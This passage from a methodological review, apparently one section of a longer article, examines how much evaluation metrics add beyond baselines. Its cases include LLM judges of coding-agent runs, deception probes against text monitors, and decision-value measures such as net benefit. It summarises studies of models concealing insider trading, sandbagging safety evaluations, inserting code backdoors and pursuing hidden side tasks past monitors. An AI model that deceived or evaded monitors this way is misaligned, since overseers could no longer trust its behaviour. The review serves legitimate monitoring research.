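| 32B | 0.728 | 0.050 (0.013 to 0.095) |

The 14B judge with reasoning adds about a third as much information to the outcome and the cost as the 32B judge does, and no more than the 14B judge without reasoning. Yet its raw AUC is nearly as high as the 32B judge's and clearly higher than that of the 14B judge without reasoning. Reasoning seems to have helped it mainly to recover information that was already in the outcome and the cost.

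Only the 32B judge's gain has an interval that excludes zero, but that alone does not show that this judge adds more than the others. Yan and colleagues therefore compared the gains directly on the same runs. The 32B judge's gain exceeded each of the other four by 0.027 to 0.036, and the intervals for all four differences excluded zero.

They found a similar pattern in a second family of judges. Gemma-3-27B added 0.049, while the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma added 0.003 or less. They also tested published methods for scoring an agent's work. One of these, Agent-as-a-Judge, had a raw AUC of 0.718 and added 0.034. Gemma-3-27B had almost the same raw AUC, 0.717, but added nearly 1.5 times as much. Without intervals for these extra judges, it is unclear whether that difference is real.

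After looking at 312 pilot runs, Yan and colleagues chose to average the judge's five ratings instead of using its overall score. This could have favoured the judges. The 32B judge's overall score added only 0.030. The choice doesn't seem to have inflated the main result, because the gain was 0.061 on the 943 later runs, compared with 0.031 in the pilot. However, the later runs include every run by the 4B agent, on which the judge was most useful.

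### How the gain depends on the baseline

The 32B judge's gain shrinks as the baseline grows:

| Baseline | AUC without the judge | AUC with the judge | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible outcome | 0.668 | 0.820 | 0.152 (0.094 to 0.208) |
| Outcome and cost | 0.826 | 0.876 | 0.050 (0.020 to 0.081) |
| Outcome, cost and eight counters | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.020 (0.002 to 0.038) |

These intervals hold the fitted regressions fixed. Refitting widens the second to between 0.013 and 0.095 and the third to between −0.001 and 0.048.

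For an evaluator who knew only the visible outcome, adding the cost figures, which every agent system can record for free, would raise the AUC from 0.668 to 0.826. The judge would also be very useful to this evaluator, but its gain is slightly smaller than the 0.158 from the cost figures.

The counters record simple facts about the agent's behaviour, such as how many files it read and whether it ever ran its own test. Yan and colleagues conclude that these counters can recover most of what the judge adds, because the judge's gain falls from 0.050 to 0.020 once they are in the baseline. The two AUC columns make this doubtful. If the counters had supplied the judge's information, adding them should have raised the baseline towards 0.876. The baseline rose by only 0.001, and the gain shrank because the forecast that included the judge became worse.

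The counters may still contain some of the judge's information. Each of the eight needs its own weight, and errors in those weights could have reduced the baseline's accuracy about as much as the counters increased it. Data from more repositories could settle this. On the present data, recording the counters instead of paying for the judge would have given an AUC of 0.827 in new repositories, compared with 0.876 for using the judge. With all of this information available, it would have been best to leave the counters out.

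### Checks on the gain

To find out how small a gain their procedure could detect, Yan and colleagues injected synthetic scores of known strength. One had the same raw AUC as the 32B judge, 0.728, and raised the combined AUC by 0.053. The procedure detected this gain in all 15 trials. It also detected, every time, the 0.024 gain from a weaker score with a raw AUC of 0.650.

The smaller judges' gains, between 0.014 and 0.023, are all below the weakest gain in that check, so the study cannot show that those judges add nothing. Small real gains may be more likely than none, because when Yan and colleagues shuffled the 32B judge's ratings between tasks, the gain exceeded 0.008 only 5% of the time.

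A further check varied how much the synthetic score overlapped with the baseline forecast. With a correlation of 0.14 between them, the same as for the real judge, the procedure detected the score in all 30 trials. At 0.37 it succeeded in 18 of 30, and at 0.61 in none. For a fixed raw AUC, more overlap leaves less new information to find, so the missed detections don't necessarily mean that the procedure is insensitive. A judge with a raw AUC of 0.728 could therefore add 0.05 to this baseline or almost nothing, depending on the overlap.

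The gain also varied between agents:

| Agent whose runs the judge rated | AUC of outcome and cost | Gain from the 32B judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.652 | 0.110 (0.039 to 0.183) |
| 8B | 0.862 | 0.020 (−0.009 to 0.050) |
| 14B | 0.836 | 0.012 (−0.003 to 0.028) |

Yan and colleagues suggest that the judge is most useful where the visible outcome and cost are least informative. In support of this, the judge raised the AUC from 0.644 to 0.746 among the 722 tests that failed on the buggy code, which the visible outcome cannot tell apart. The overall gain of 0.050 is thus an average that depends on the mix of agents. For a team that uses only the stronger agents, 0.01 or 0.02 would be a better guess.

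A more serious limitation is that two repositories, sympy and xarray, supplied 190 of the 208 good tests (91%). When sympy was held out, 58 of the 76 good tests left for training came from xarray, and when xarray was held out, 132 of 150 came from sympy. The study therefore mostly tests whether a relationship found in one of these two repositories holds in the other. The bootstrap resamples tasks, not repositories, so its intervals do not include the uncertainty about how an eighth repository would differ.

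The pooled AUC has a related problem. A third repository, sphinx, had 295 runs but only one good test. About 28% of the pairs behind the AUC compare a good test with a bad run from sphinx. A judge could raise its AUC simply by giving sphinx runs low ratings, which wouldn't help a developer choose between two tests for the same bug. To remove such differences, Yan and colleagues found 46 pairs of runs with the same agent, task and visible outcome, where only one run had produced a good test. The 32B judge rated the good run higher in 26 pairs and lower in nine, with 11 ties. That is better than chance (p = 0.006), although the two runs in a pair could still differ in cost.

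### What happens when the judge knows the outcome

Yan and colleagues also varied what the 32B judge saw, using the same runs and rating instructions each time.

| Information given to the judge | AUC alone | Gain over outcome and cost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the run | 0.728 | 0.050 (0.020 to 0.081) |
| Record and the real fix | 0.744 | 0.052 (0.024 to 0.082) |
| Record and the visible outcome | 0.831 | 0.056 (0.027 to 0.087) |
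| Record without tool outputs | 0.718 | 0.036 (0.013 to 0.061) |

The visible outcome had by far the largest effect on the raw AUC, raising it by 0.103. Yan and colleagues are suspicious of the 0.056 gain in that row because the baseline already contains the outcome, and they argue that genuine information cannot appear twice. They think the judge restates the outcome in a form that the regression can exploit, which a reader could mistake for insight into the agent's work.

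Conditioning on the outcome removed almost all of the inflation in the raw AUC, as it should. The raw AUC rose by 0.103, but only 0.006 of that rise is left once the baseline includes the outcome and cost. Most of the 0.056 gain over that baseline is the 0.050 that the judge gained without being told anything.

In Yan and colleagues' study, a regression that combined the visible outcome with the judge's original ratings reached an AUC of 0.820. When the judge was given the outcome, its ratings reached 0.831 without any regression, so it seems to have combined the same two pieces of information. Yan and colleagues also added these informed ratings to a baseline that already contained the original ratings and their interactions with the outcome. The interval for the further gain ran from −0.005 to 0.027, which includes zero, so they accept that their claim of contamination rests on the raw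 AUC and not on the increment.

Their warning still applies to anyone who reports a raw AUC, because the same judge had an AUC of both 0.728 and 0.831 on the same runs. It matters much less for an increment over a baseline that includes the outcome, because the leaked information is then a baseline covariate and adjustment can remove the contamination. If the judge had learned whether the test passed after the real fix, no baseline could have corrected for it.

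Showing the 32B judge the real fix had little effect, which is surprising because a judge could in principle use the fix to work out whether the test would pass. Removing the tool outputs, which left only the agent's own account of its work, made no clear difference to the 32B judge but lowered the 14B judge's AUC by 0.047 (0.005 to 0.089).

### Deception probes and text monitors

The same question applies to activation probes, with a text monitor as the baseline. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect deceptive responses. Their test cases included a simulated trader that concealed insider trading and a model that deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. AUC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, and a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses caught 95% to 99% of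 deceptive responses.

These figures do not show what the probe adds, because another model might have caught the same deceptions by reading the text. Suppose a probe and a text monitor each have an AUC of 0.94, and their scores are normally distributed with equal variance among honest and deceptive responses. For each score, the averages of the two groups are then 2.2 standard deviations apart. If the scores have correlation ρ within each group, the best combination increases this distance by a factor of √(2/(1 + ρ)). Although the probe's own AUC is always 0.94, adding it to the text monitor raises the AUC by 0.046 (to 0.986) if ρ = 0, by 0.024 if ρ = 0.5, and not at all if ρ = 1.

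Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, proposed judging a probe by how much it improves a text monitor. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to detect deception, first from the text alone and then from the text plus the probe's score for each token. The black-to-white boost is the difference in performance. They used the probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and five datasets: role-played lies, deceptive claims diluted with honest ones, insider trading, deliberate underperformance on questions about dangerous knowledge, and code that might contain a backdoor.

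The monitor generally did better with the probe scores than without them, but on the backdoored code it did worse. Parrack and colleagues call the boosts "weak but encouraging". The probe looked much stronger by itself. When they averaged its scores over each response, it had a mean AUC of 0.94 across the five datasets and caught 97% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate.

The boost roughly measures incremental value, but it also depends on how well the monitor uses the scores. A language model may give an unhelpful score too much influence, whereas a regression can ignore it. The result for backdoored code therefore does not prove that the probe had no useful information there, and the small boosts elsewhere may understate what a better combination would gain. Fitting a regression to the monitor's rating and the probe's average score, then testing it on a dataset not used for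 fitting, would show whether the probe adds information, separately from how well the monitor uses it.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combined the scores of probes and text monitors, although to detect high-stakes conversations rather than deception. Many pairs did better than either the probe or the monitor alone, which suggests that the two scores contain different information. However, combining a probe with the very small model Gemma-3-1B did much worse than using the probe alone. The probe also easily beat a classifier based only on word statistics, so it was relying on more than typical words.

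Text monitors have also improved since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which leaves less for a probe to add. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts to detect agents pursuing a hidden side task. On SHADE-Arena, a set of 14 scenarios, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987 and the best text monitor had 0.977. On BashArena, a larger set of tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

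This is a side-by-side comparison, but the baseline is so strong that the increment must fall in a narrow range. The best combination of the two has an AUC at least as high as the probe's and no higher than 1. If the reported AUCs are exact, adding the probe to the text monitor would therefore raise the AUC by between 0.010 and 0.023 in SHADE-Arena and between 0.004 and 0.024 in BashArena. The text monitors were given only the agent's actions, not its reasoning, and the probe would probably add less to a monitor with both.

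In another experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues made the text uninformative. They had two models deny having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a text monitor should not have been able to tell the lies from the true denials. The probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995, and nearly all of that performance is incremental to the text. However, the two models may also differ in ways unrelated to honesty. The probe had not learned to tell these two models apart, since its training data consisted mostly of falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the conversation, but a comparison of many such pairs of models would be more convincing.

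### Response length as the baseline

The simplest signal about a response is its length. Language models tend to write more when they are wrong, and many scores meant to measure a model's uncertainty also depend on length. For example, the negative log-probability of a whole answer grows with every token. Such a score can predict errors well but add little to what a word count already predicts.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, tested this directly. They studied systems in which several language models discuss a question before answering it, and used uncertainty scores to predict whether the final answer was correct. For each of 20 combinations of benchmark, system and model, they fitted a logistic regression of correctness on length, then added each score. The averages below include UMAS, the score they propose.

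| Score | AUC alone | AUC among answers of similar length | Gain in AUC over length | Combinations with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoA (token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers) | 0.625 | 0.587 | 0.020 | 10 of 20 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.621 | 0.584 | 0.018 | 5 of 20 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.617 | 0.611 | 0.041 | 12 of 20 |
| Perplexity (log-probability per token) | 0.560 | 0.579 | 0.019 | 5 of 20 |
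| UMAS | 0.745 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 14 of 20 |
| Length alone | 0.663 | 0.560 | – | – |

The first four scores can be worth keeping even though length alone has a higher raw AUC than any of them. Predictive entropy adds 0.041 to the AUC of length alone, twice as much as CoCoA, which has a slightly higher raw AUC. Perplexity has by far the lowest raw AUC but adds about as much as the log-probability.

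UMAS adds the most. Because it builds on log-probabilities, Li and colleagues also tested it against a stronger baseline that combined the answer's log-probability and length with the length of the whole discussion. UMAS still added 0.041. They don't mention held-out questions when describing these tests, so all the gains may be in-sample and somewhat too high.

UMAS alone beats length alone by 0.082 but adds only 0.056 to the regression baseline. This seems to break the rule that a metric adds at least as much as its side-by-side advantage, probably because the regression baseline is stronger than raw length. Ranking the longest answers as the riskiest works badly on a benchmark where longer answers are more often right, but a regression fitted to that benchmark reverses the ranking.

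Comparing only answers of similar length, a common alternative to regression, can fail to remove the influence of length completely, as the third column of the table shows. Li and colleagues divided the answers into four groups by length, but the groups were so wide that length still had an AUC of 0.560 within them. Part of the remaining AUC of 0.584 for log-probability may therefore also be due to length.

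*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. It compared responses within ten groups of similar length, which reduced length's own AUC from 0.686 to 0.524. TokUR, which needs five extra passes through the model, had the highest raw AUC of the existing methods tested, at 0.696. Within the length groups, its AUC fell to 0.602. Average predictive entropy, which takes much less computation, fell only from 0.673 to 0.658.

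Braun and colleagues also tested what a model's activations add to its output probabilities. They measured how closely the activations at the end of the reasoning aligned with directions associated with words for doubt, and multiplied this alignment by the average predictive entropy. Among responses of similar length, the product had a higher AUC than entropy alone in all three models they tested, by 0.023 for Gemma 4, 0.021 for Qwen3.5 and 0.057 for Magistral 1.1. The method uses no correctness labels, so it cannot overfit them as a trained probe can. Of the results in these studies, this one comes closest to showing that activations contain information about errors beyond both length and output probabilities.

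Length can also bias the labels used to validate a metric. Many studies label an answer as wrong if it has a low ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that ROUGE marked nearly all answers longer than 100 tokens as wrong, whether or not they were. For one model's answers to questions from Google searches, perplexity had an AUC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels, but only 0.584 with labels from a language-model judge, which agreed much better with human reviewers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) explains that a length bias shared by the score and the label can inflate or deflate a method's apparent performance. Adding length to the baseline removes much of this distortion, though using better labels is more reliable.

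*The Illusion of Progress* also reports that some complex detectors of false answers correlate with length at more than 0.8, and suggests that they may mainly detect length. In the same data, simple length measures had about the same AUC as several of the detectors. The detectors therefore seem likely to add little to length, but the study did not test whether using both works better than using length alone.

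### Faithfulness and accuracy

Accuracy is the usual rival explanation for scores on measures of faithfulness, the extent to which a model's written reasoning determines its answer. The unit of analysis is again larger than a single response, in this case a whole model. Bentham and Stringham (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, examined a measure based on how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning. After they corrected the measure for each model's preference for certain answer options, it tracked accuracy closely across models (R² = 0.74). They concluded that this raises doubts about the measure's validity.

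*RFEval* (2026) tests faithfulness by giving a model reasoning that supports a wrong answer. A faithful model should follow that reasoning and answer wrongly. Across combinations of model and task, faithfulness and accuracy were weakly related overall. After adjustment for average differences between models and between tasks, the correlation was 0.09, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.31.

The two findings are compatible because Bentham and Stringham compared models with one another, while the adjustment in *RFEval* removes differences between models. A faithfulness score could therefore overlap heavily with accuracy when an evaluator is choosing between models, but hardly at all when she compares one model's performance across tasks. Testing incremental value would also require an outcome that faithfulness should predict, such as how often a monitor that reads a model's reasoning catches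 its harmful actions.

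## From better prediction to better decisions

Adding the 32B judge's ratings to the visible outcome and the cost raised the AUC for coding-agent runs from 0.826 to 0.876. A developer deciding whether to pay for that judge also needs to know how its ratings would change what she does. If she would check the same runs by hand with or without them, the better forecasts don't help her. The value of the ratings for her decisions depends on the consequences of her mistakes as well as the accuracy of her forecasts.

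### The threshold for acting

Suppose a company has to decide, for each run of an AI agent, whether a person should review the work before it takes effect. Reviewing a harmless run wastes one unit of staff time. Reviewing a harmful run prevents damage worth nine units, after subtracting the cost of the review. If the risk of harm is p, a review has an expected benefit of 9p − (1 − p), which is above zero when p is above 0.1. In general:

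threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) applies this to statins, which lower cholesterol. A proposed threshold of 7.5% risk for starting treatment implies that missing someone who will develop cardiovascular disease is about 12 times worse than a false alarm.

Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, derives the same kind of threshold for choosing between monitoring a patient and treating her aggressively. He points out that the doctor only needs to know which side of the threshold the risk is on, not its precise value. If a run's true risk is 0.60, correcting a forecast of 0.30 improves the expected log score by 0.19, but the run goes to review with either forecast. If the true risk is 0.12, correcting a forecast of 0.09 improves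 the expected log score by only 0.005, but it changes the decision. That decision matters less, though, because a review is worth an average of 0.2 units at a risk of 0.12, compared with 5 units at 0.60.

### What an extra measurement is worth

For cases with the same baseline, the value of also seeing the metric is the average benefit of the best choice with it, minus the benefit of the best choice without it:

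value of S = E[max E(u | B, S)] − max E(u | B)

Here u is the benefit of an action given what happens, each maximum is over the possible actions, and the outer average is over the metric's possible values. Manski notes that the difference can't be negative, by Jensen's inequality. Intuitively, a forecaster who knows the true risks can always ignore the metric and choose as before. The difference is zero if the same action is best for every value of the metric.

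In a hypothetical example, 6% of the company's runs are harmful and it has no other information, so it reviews none of them. Two metrics are available:

| Metric | Risk after seeing it | Gain in log score | Benefit per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% for a third of runs, 9% for the rest | 0.025 | 0 units |
| B | 15% for a tenth of runs, 5% for the rest | 0.006 | 50 units |

Metric A provides four times as much information, but it never raises the estimated risk of any run above 10%, so the company still reviews no runs. Metric B flags 100 runs, 15 of them harmful. Reviewing those 100 runs prevents 135 units of damage and wastes 85 units of staff time.

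The value can be negative when the forecaster has to estimate the risks, because errors in the metric's weight can put runs on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Net benefit

An evaluator can measure decision value on real cases by counting alarms:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of cases and p the risk threshold for acting. The factor p/(1 − p) is the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of a true one. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%. His threshold implies that he considers missing a cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

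At the company's threshold of 0.1, a false alarm costs a ninth of what a true alarm gains. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 runs are harmful:

| Policy | True alarms | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review everything | 80 | 920 | −0.022 |
| Baseline | 60 | 180 | 0.040 |
| Baseline and metric | 64 | 171 | 0.045 |

The metric adds 0.005, which is equivalent to catching five more harmful runs per 1,000 with no more false alarms. It actually catches four more and avoids nine false alarms, which together are worth one more catch. The first two rows matter because, as *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* explains, a classifier is useful only if it beats both acting on every case and acting on none.

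The company then has to compare this gain with the cost of the metric. Five true alarms are worth 45 unnecessary reviews. If a review costs $20, the company should pay up to $900 per 1,000 runs for the metric, or 90 cents per run. It could spend less by running the metric only where the baseline risk is close to 0.1, because its result is unlikely to change the decision elsewhere.

The same test can be valuable at one threshold and harmful at another. Meehl's sign for psychosis correctly flags 85 people in 1,000 and wrongly flags 135. If a missed case and a false alarm are equally serious, the threshold is 0.5 and the net benefit is 0.085 − 0.135 = −0.05, which is worse than diagnosing nobody. At a threshold of 0.1, the net benefit is 0.085 − 0.015 = 0.07, which is better than diagnosing everybody or nobody, since both have a net benefit of zero.

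People often disagree about the threshold, so researchers plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest reading it as a graph of benefit against preference. If adding the metric gives the highest net benefit at every threshold that users might reasonably choose, they don't have to agree on a threshold.

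### Must the gain be statistically significant?

The gain in the example could easily be luck. If the metric caught ten harmful runs that the baseline missed, and missed six that the baseline caught, the difference between ten and six would have a p-value of 0.45.

Manski argues that statistical significance is the wrong standard for choosing between options, because it ignores how much harm each error would do and puts the burden of proof on the new option. He cites an early trial of a drug combination for COVID-19 in which 19 of 99 treated patients died, compared with 25 of 100 who received standard care. The investigators reported no benefit because their confidence intervals included zero.

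He recommends judging a decision rule by its regret, which is the probability of choosing the worse option multiplied by the loss from doing so. In common settings, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret is close to choosing the treatment with the best average result in the trial. By that rule, the company should use the metric if the observed gain exceeds its cost, even at p = 0.45. This is reasonable for a single metric chosen in advance, but not for one picked as the best of many.

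### What each measure of gain rewards

| Measure | What improves it | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | Giving higher probabilities to what happened, especially by avoiding confident mistakes | Whether any choice changes |
| Mean error | Forecasts that are closer to the outcomes on average | Which side of the threshold a forecast is on |
| AUC | Ranking more positive cases above negative ones | The size of the predicted risks and the costs of errors |
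| Rank correlation | Putting more pairs of cases in the right order | How much the cases in a pair differ, and whether they are near the cut-off |
| Net reclassification index | Moving positive cases to higher risks and negative cases to lower ones | Whether the new risks are accurate |
| Net benefit | More true alarms or fewer false ones at a stated threshold | Improvements that do not change a choice |

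Cook warns that a statistically significant improvement in fit may be too small, or affect too few people, to influence any decision. The AUC depends only on ranks, so it can fail to reflect large changes in estimated risk among the patients whose treatment is in question.

The log score and the Brier score are both strictly proper. As *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* explains, this means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. Mean absolute error lacks this property for yes-or-no outcomes. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecaster minimises her expected absolute error by predicting zero.

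A proper score can still favour the less useful option. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) found that the Brier score did this in each of four common medical scenarios. The company's baseline rule is a simple example, if an alarm counts as a forecast of 1 and no alarm as a forecast of 0. The rule makes 200 errors in 1,000 runs, so its Brier score is 0.20. Never raising an alarm makes only 80 errors and scores 0.08, which is better, even though it catches nothing.

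F1, the official score of R-Judge, can also favour the wrong rule. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently with their clinical utility* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) found that F1 was higher for a more specific cancer test even when missing a cancer was much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The company's baseline rule has an F1 of 0.38. A stricter rule with 40 true and 20 false alarms has a higher F1 (0.57) but a slightly lower net benefit (0.038 compared with 0.040).

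Manski goes further and says he knows of no use of the ROC curve, the graph of true-positive against false-positive rates that defines the AUC, that coherently informs clinical decisions. This is too strong. The baseline rule catches 75% of harmful runs and flags 19.6% of harmless ones. These two rates are a point on the ROC curve, and they are enough to calculate the rule's net benefit once the company knows the threshold and the share of runs that are harmful. The AUC doesn't take the threshold or that share into account.

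### How the net reclassification index rewards useless markers

The net reclassification index (NRI) seems closer to decisions because it counts people who move between risk categories. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, give the formula:

NRI = [P(up | event) − P(down | event)] + [P(down | no event) − P(up | no event)]

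A category-free version counts any rise or fall in predicted risk. The company's example has two categories, review and no review. The metric moves a net 4 of 80 harmful runs into review and a net 9 of 920 harmless runs out of it, so the NRI is 0.050 + 0.010 = 0.060.

This sum weights the two proportions equally, so it treats one true alarm as worth 11.5 false alarms (920/80), whatever the company's real costs are. That weighting is correct only when the threshold equals the event rate, here 0.08. Cook shows that the event rate is a poor default threshold using the Women's Health Study, where the average ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was about 3% and a threshold at that level would label 28% of the women as high risk.

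A more serious problem is that the NRI can be positive for an uninformative marker. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, simulated data on 10,000 people in which four markers had no relation to cardiovascular events. They fitted two models to 419 of these people, one with a baseline risk score and one with the score and the four markers, and tested both on the other 9,581. Adding the markers lowered the AUC by 0.012, as one would expect from added noise. But the category-free NRI was 0.129 and the two-category NRI was 0.023, both with p < .001. Over 100 repetitions, the category-free NRI was significantly positive 62% of the time and the two-category NRI 82% of the time, while the change in AUC was never significantly positive.

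The fitted weights suggest how this happened. When Pepe and colleagues added the useless markers, the weight on the baseline score rose from 2.03 to 2.09 and the intercept fell. Predicted risk was therefore more likely to rise for people with high baseline scores, who had more events, than for people with low scores. The category-free NRI counted this as improvement from the new markers, although the information was already in the baseline score.

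In *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015) confirmed with simulations and a theoretical example that the NRI can be large merely because a model fits badly, even when the model is tested on unseen data. They found that measures based on the ROC curve, net benefit and the Brier score don't have this problem. In *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, Hilden and Gerds simulated data in which the NRI and a related index indicated an improvement over the true model, although no new information had been added.

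Enserro and Miller report that Leening and colleagues argue Hilden and Gerds's example doesn't apply, because standard fitting methods automatically make the average predicted risk match the average outcome. But that match holds only on the data used for fitting, and Pepe and colleagues still got the false result on new people when they used ordinary logistic regression. An evaluator loses little by reporting net benefit instead.

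### A study of robot training data

*From Association to Decision Value* (Serikbayev, Basit and Shafique, 2026) followed one metric from reliability through to selection. A robotics team may have many corpora, or collections of recorded demonstrations, and want to know which will produce the best robot without training on every one. The metric is the "switch rate", which is how often the program that produced the demonstrations changes its first response when it is shown the same camera image with a goal that requires a right turn instead of a left turn.

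They created 136 corpora for a simulated four-legged robot, using demonstrators with 10 to 50,000 episodes of practice. The target was the share of 48 test scenes in which a vision-language model trained on the corpus made the correct first turn for both goals. The baseline model used the demonstrator's accuracy and two measures of how varied its instructions and actions were. They fitted nested models on 56 corpora, then forecast the results for the other 80 and selected the 16 with the highest forecasts. They fixed the predictors, the test corpora and the number to select before seeing the test results.

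The switch rate had a reliability of 0.802 and a rank correlation of 0.467 with the target across all 136 corpora (0.356 across the 80 test corpora). Adding it to the baseline improved the log score by 0.059 nats, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.133. Other measures moved in different directions:

| Measure on the 80 test corpora | Baseline | Baseline and switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.110 | 0.096 |
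| Ordinary (Pearson) correlation | 0.887 | 0.900 |
| Rank correlation | 0.589 | 0.490 |
| Average quality of the 16 selected corpora | 0.838 | 0.811 |
| Number of the true best 16 selected | 5 | 4 |

The average quality of all 80 corpora was 0.708, and a perfect selection would have reached 0.916. The baseline therefore achieved about 63% of the possible improvement over random selection. Adding the switch rate reduced this share to about 50%.

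### How all of these results can hold at once

A reliability of 0.802 means that the choice of test images accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the switch rate. It does not show that the switch rate predicts anything. The correlation of 0.467 does, but it does not account for the baseline, which overlaps heavily with the switch rate. The switch rate correlates at 0.72 with the demonstrator's accuracy and at 0.82 with the variety of its actions. Adding the switch rate to the baseline gained 0.059 nats, which raises the typical probability given to the actual result by about 6%. The metric failed the test set by Serikbayev and colleagues because the interval for this gain included zero.

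Mean error can fall while the ranking gets worse because a few large corrections can outweigh many small mistakes. Suppose four corpora have true qualities of 0.10, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88:

| True quality | Baseline forecast | Forecast with the metric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The metric lowers the mean error from 0.105 to 0.035, mostly by correcting the forecast for the worst corpus, which nobody would have selected. But it reverses the order of the other three, so the rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.2, and a team that selects one corpus gets 0.80 instead of 0.88.

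Something similar may have happened in the real data. The demonstrators with only 10 or 50 episodes of practice produced a cluster of poor corpora. Among the other 48 corpora, which are harder to choose between, adding the switch rate lowered the rank correlation from 0.349 to 0.172 and the quality of the selected corpora from 0.821 to 0.791.

These results do not prove that the switch rate makes selection worse. Selected quality fell by 0.027, but the interval for the change runs from −0.099 to 0.023. When Serikbayev and colleagues resampled the test images, refitted the model and selected again, the average difference in selected quality was +0.002. In three further comparisons, with changed scenes or a smaller model, the gain in log score was again positive but uncertain, and selected quality rose in one and fell in two.

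A different metric gives a clearer case of incremental value without decision value. Adding the share of training demonstrations that began with a correct turn improved the log score by 0.156 nats (0.078 to 0.225), but the corpora selected with it had a quality of 0.831, slightly below the baseline's 0.838. Serikbayev and colleagues had trained on each corpus twice. When they selected corpora using one set of results and scored them on the other, quality reached 0.874, so better choices were possible and random variation in the target does not fully explain the lack of improvement.

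They suggest that the switch rate did badly because it treats a demonstrator that turns the right way for both goals the same as one that turns the wrong way for both. In exploratory tests that separated these cases, adding only the share of images with both turns right improved the log score by 0.104 nats, and adding only the share with both wrong improved it by 0.110. Both intervals excluded zero, and selected quality was 0.846 and 0.842, respectively.

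This explanation is incomplete, because the baseline already includes accuracy. If a is the share with both turns right and b the share with both wrong, accuracy is ½ + ½(a − b). If every response is a left or right turn, the switch rate is a + b. Accuracy and the switch rate together then determine a and b exactly, so an unpenalised regression would make the same forecasts whether a, b or the switch rate was added to the baseline. The differences must come from the 10.9% of responses in which the demonstrator halted, or from the penalty that shrinks the weights. Serikbayev and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

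The metric also saves too little GPU time to justify its use. Calculating the switch rate requires no further GPU time once a team has measured the demonstrator's accuracy on the paired images, but collecting those responses takes about 4.2 minutes of GPU time per corpus. Training and testing the target model once takes only 11.5 minutes. Using a smaller model as a stand-in gave better selections (0.866) but took 13.4 minutes, longer than training and testing the target model.

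The target is also only a first step towards a useful robot. In 768 simulated journeys, the robot's first turn was correct 83% of the time, but it reached its goal only 66% of the time. The results come from one simulator and one family of demonstrators, so they show that better prediction can fail to improve selection, but not how often this happens.

### When developers select or train on the metric

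Validation studies usually cover models that developers built without regard to the metric. If the metric then influences which models developers release or how they train them, its relationship with the target may change. Applying the study's results to these later models without good reason would be what Manski calls "wishful extrapolation". He also distinguishes sampling error from identification problems like this one, which more data of the same kind cannot solve.

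Selection alone does the least damage. Suppose a regulator allows release only if a model's score on the refusal benchmark, which has a partial correlation of 0.40, is in the top fifth for its capability. If the variables are normally distributed, the released models' scores have only 22% of the original variance, and the partial correlation among those models falls to 0.20. The formula that forecasts deployment behaviour from a score is still correct. The benchmark looks weak because the regulator has already used most of its information, so dropping it from the screening would be a mistake. Collecting more records from released models won't show the regulator how the rejected ones would have behaved.

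Training on the metric is more damaging because it can change the score without changing the behaviour. Suppose a developer trains a model on prompts like those in the benchmark, and this raises its capability-adjusted score by one standard deviation but has no effect in deployment. The old formula's forecast is then too favourable by 0.40 standard deviations of the part of the deployment record that capability does not explain. If developers do this to different degrees, and the differences double the variance of the adjusted score, the partial correlation falls from 0.40 to 0.28. Reporting the best of several benchmark runs has a similar effect, which is why the evaluator's declaration specified a single run.

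A small loss of validity can remove all of a metric's decision value. In the company's example, the metric raised net benefit from 0.040 to 0.045. That gain disappears if developers train agents in a way that hides some harmful runs from the metric, so that true alarms fall from 64 to 59 while false alarms stay the same. If true alarms fall any further, the company would be better off with the baseline alone.

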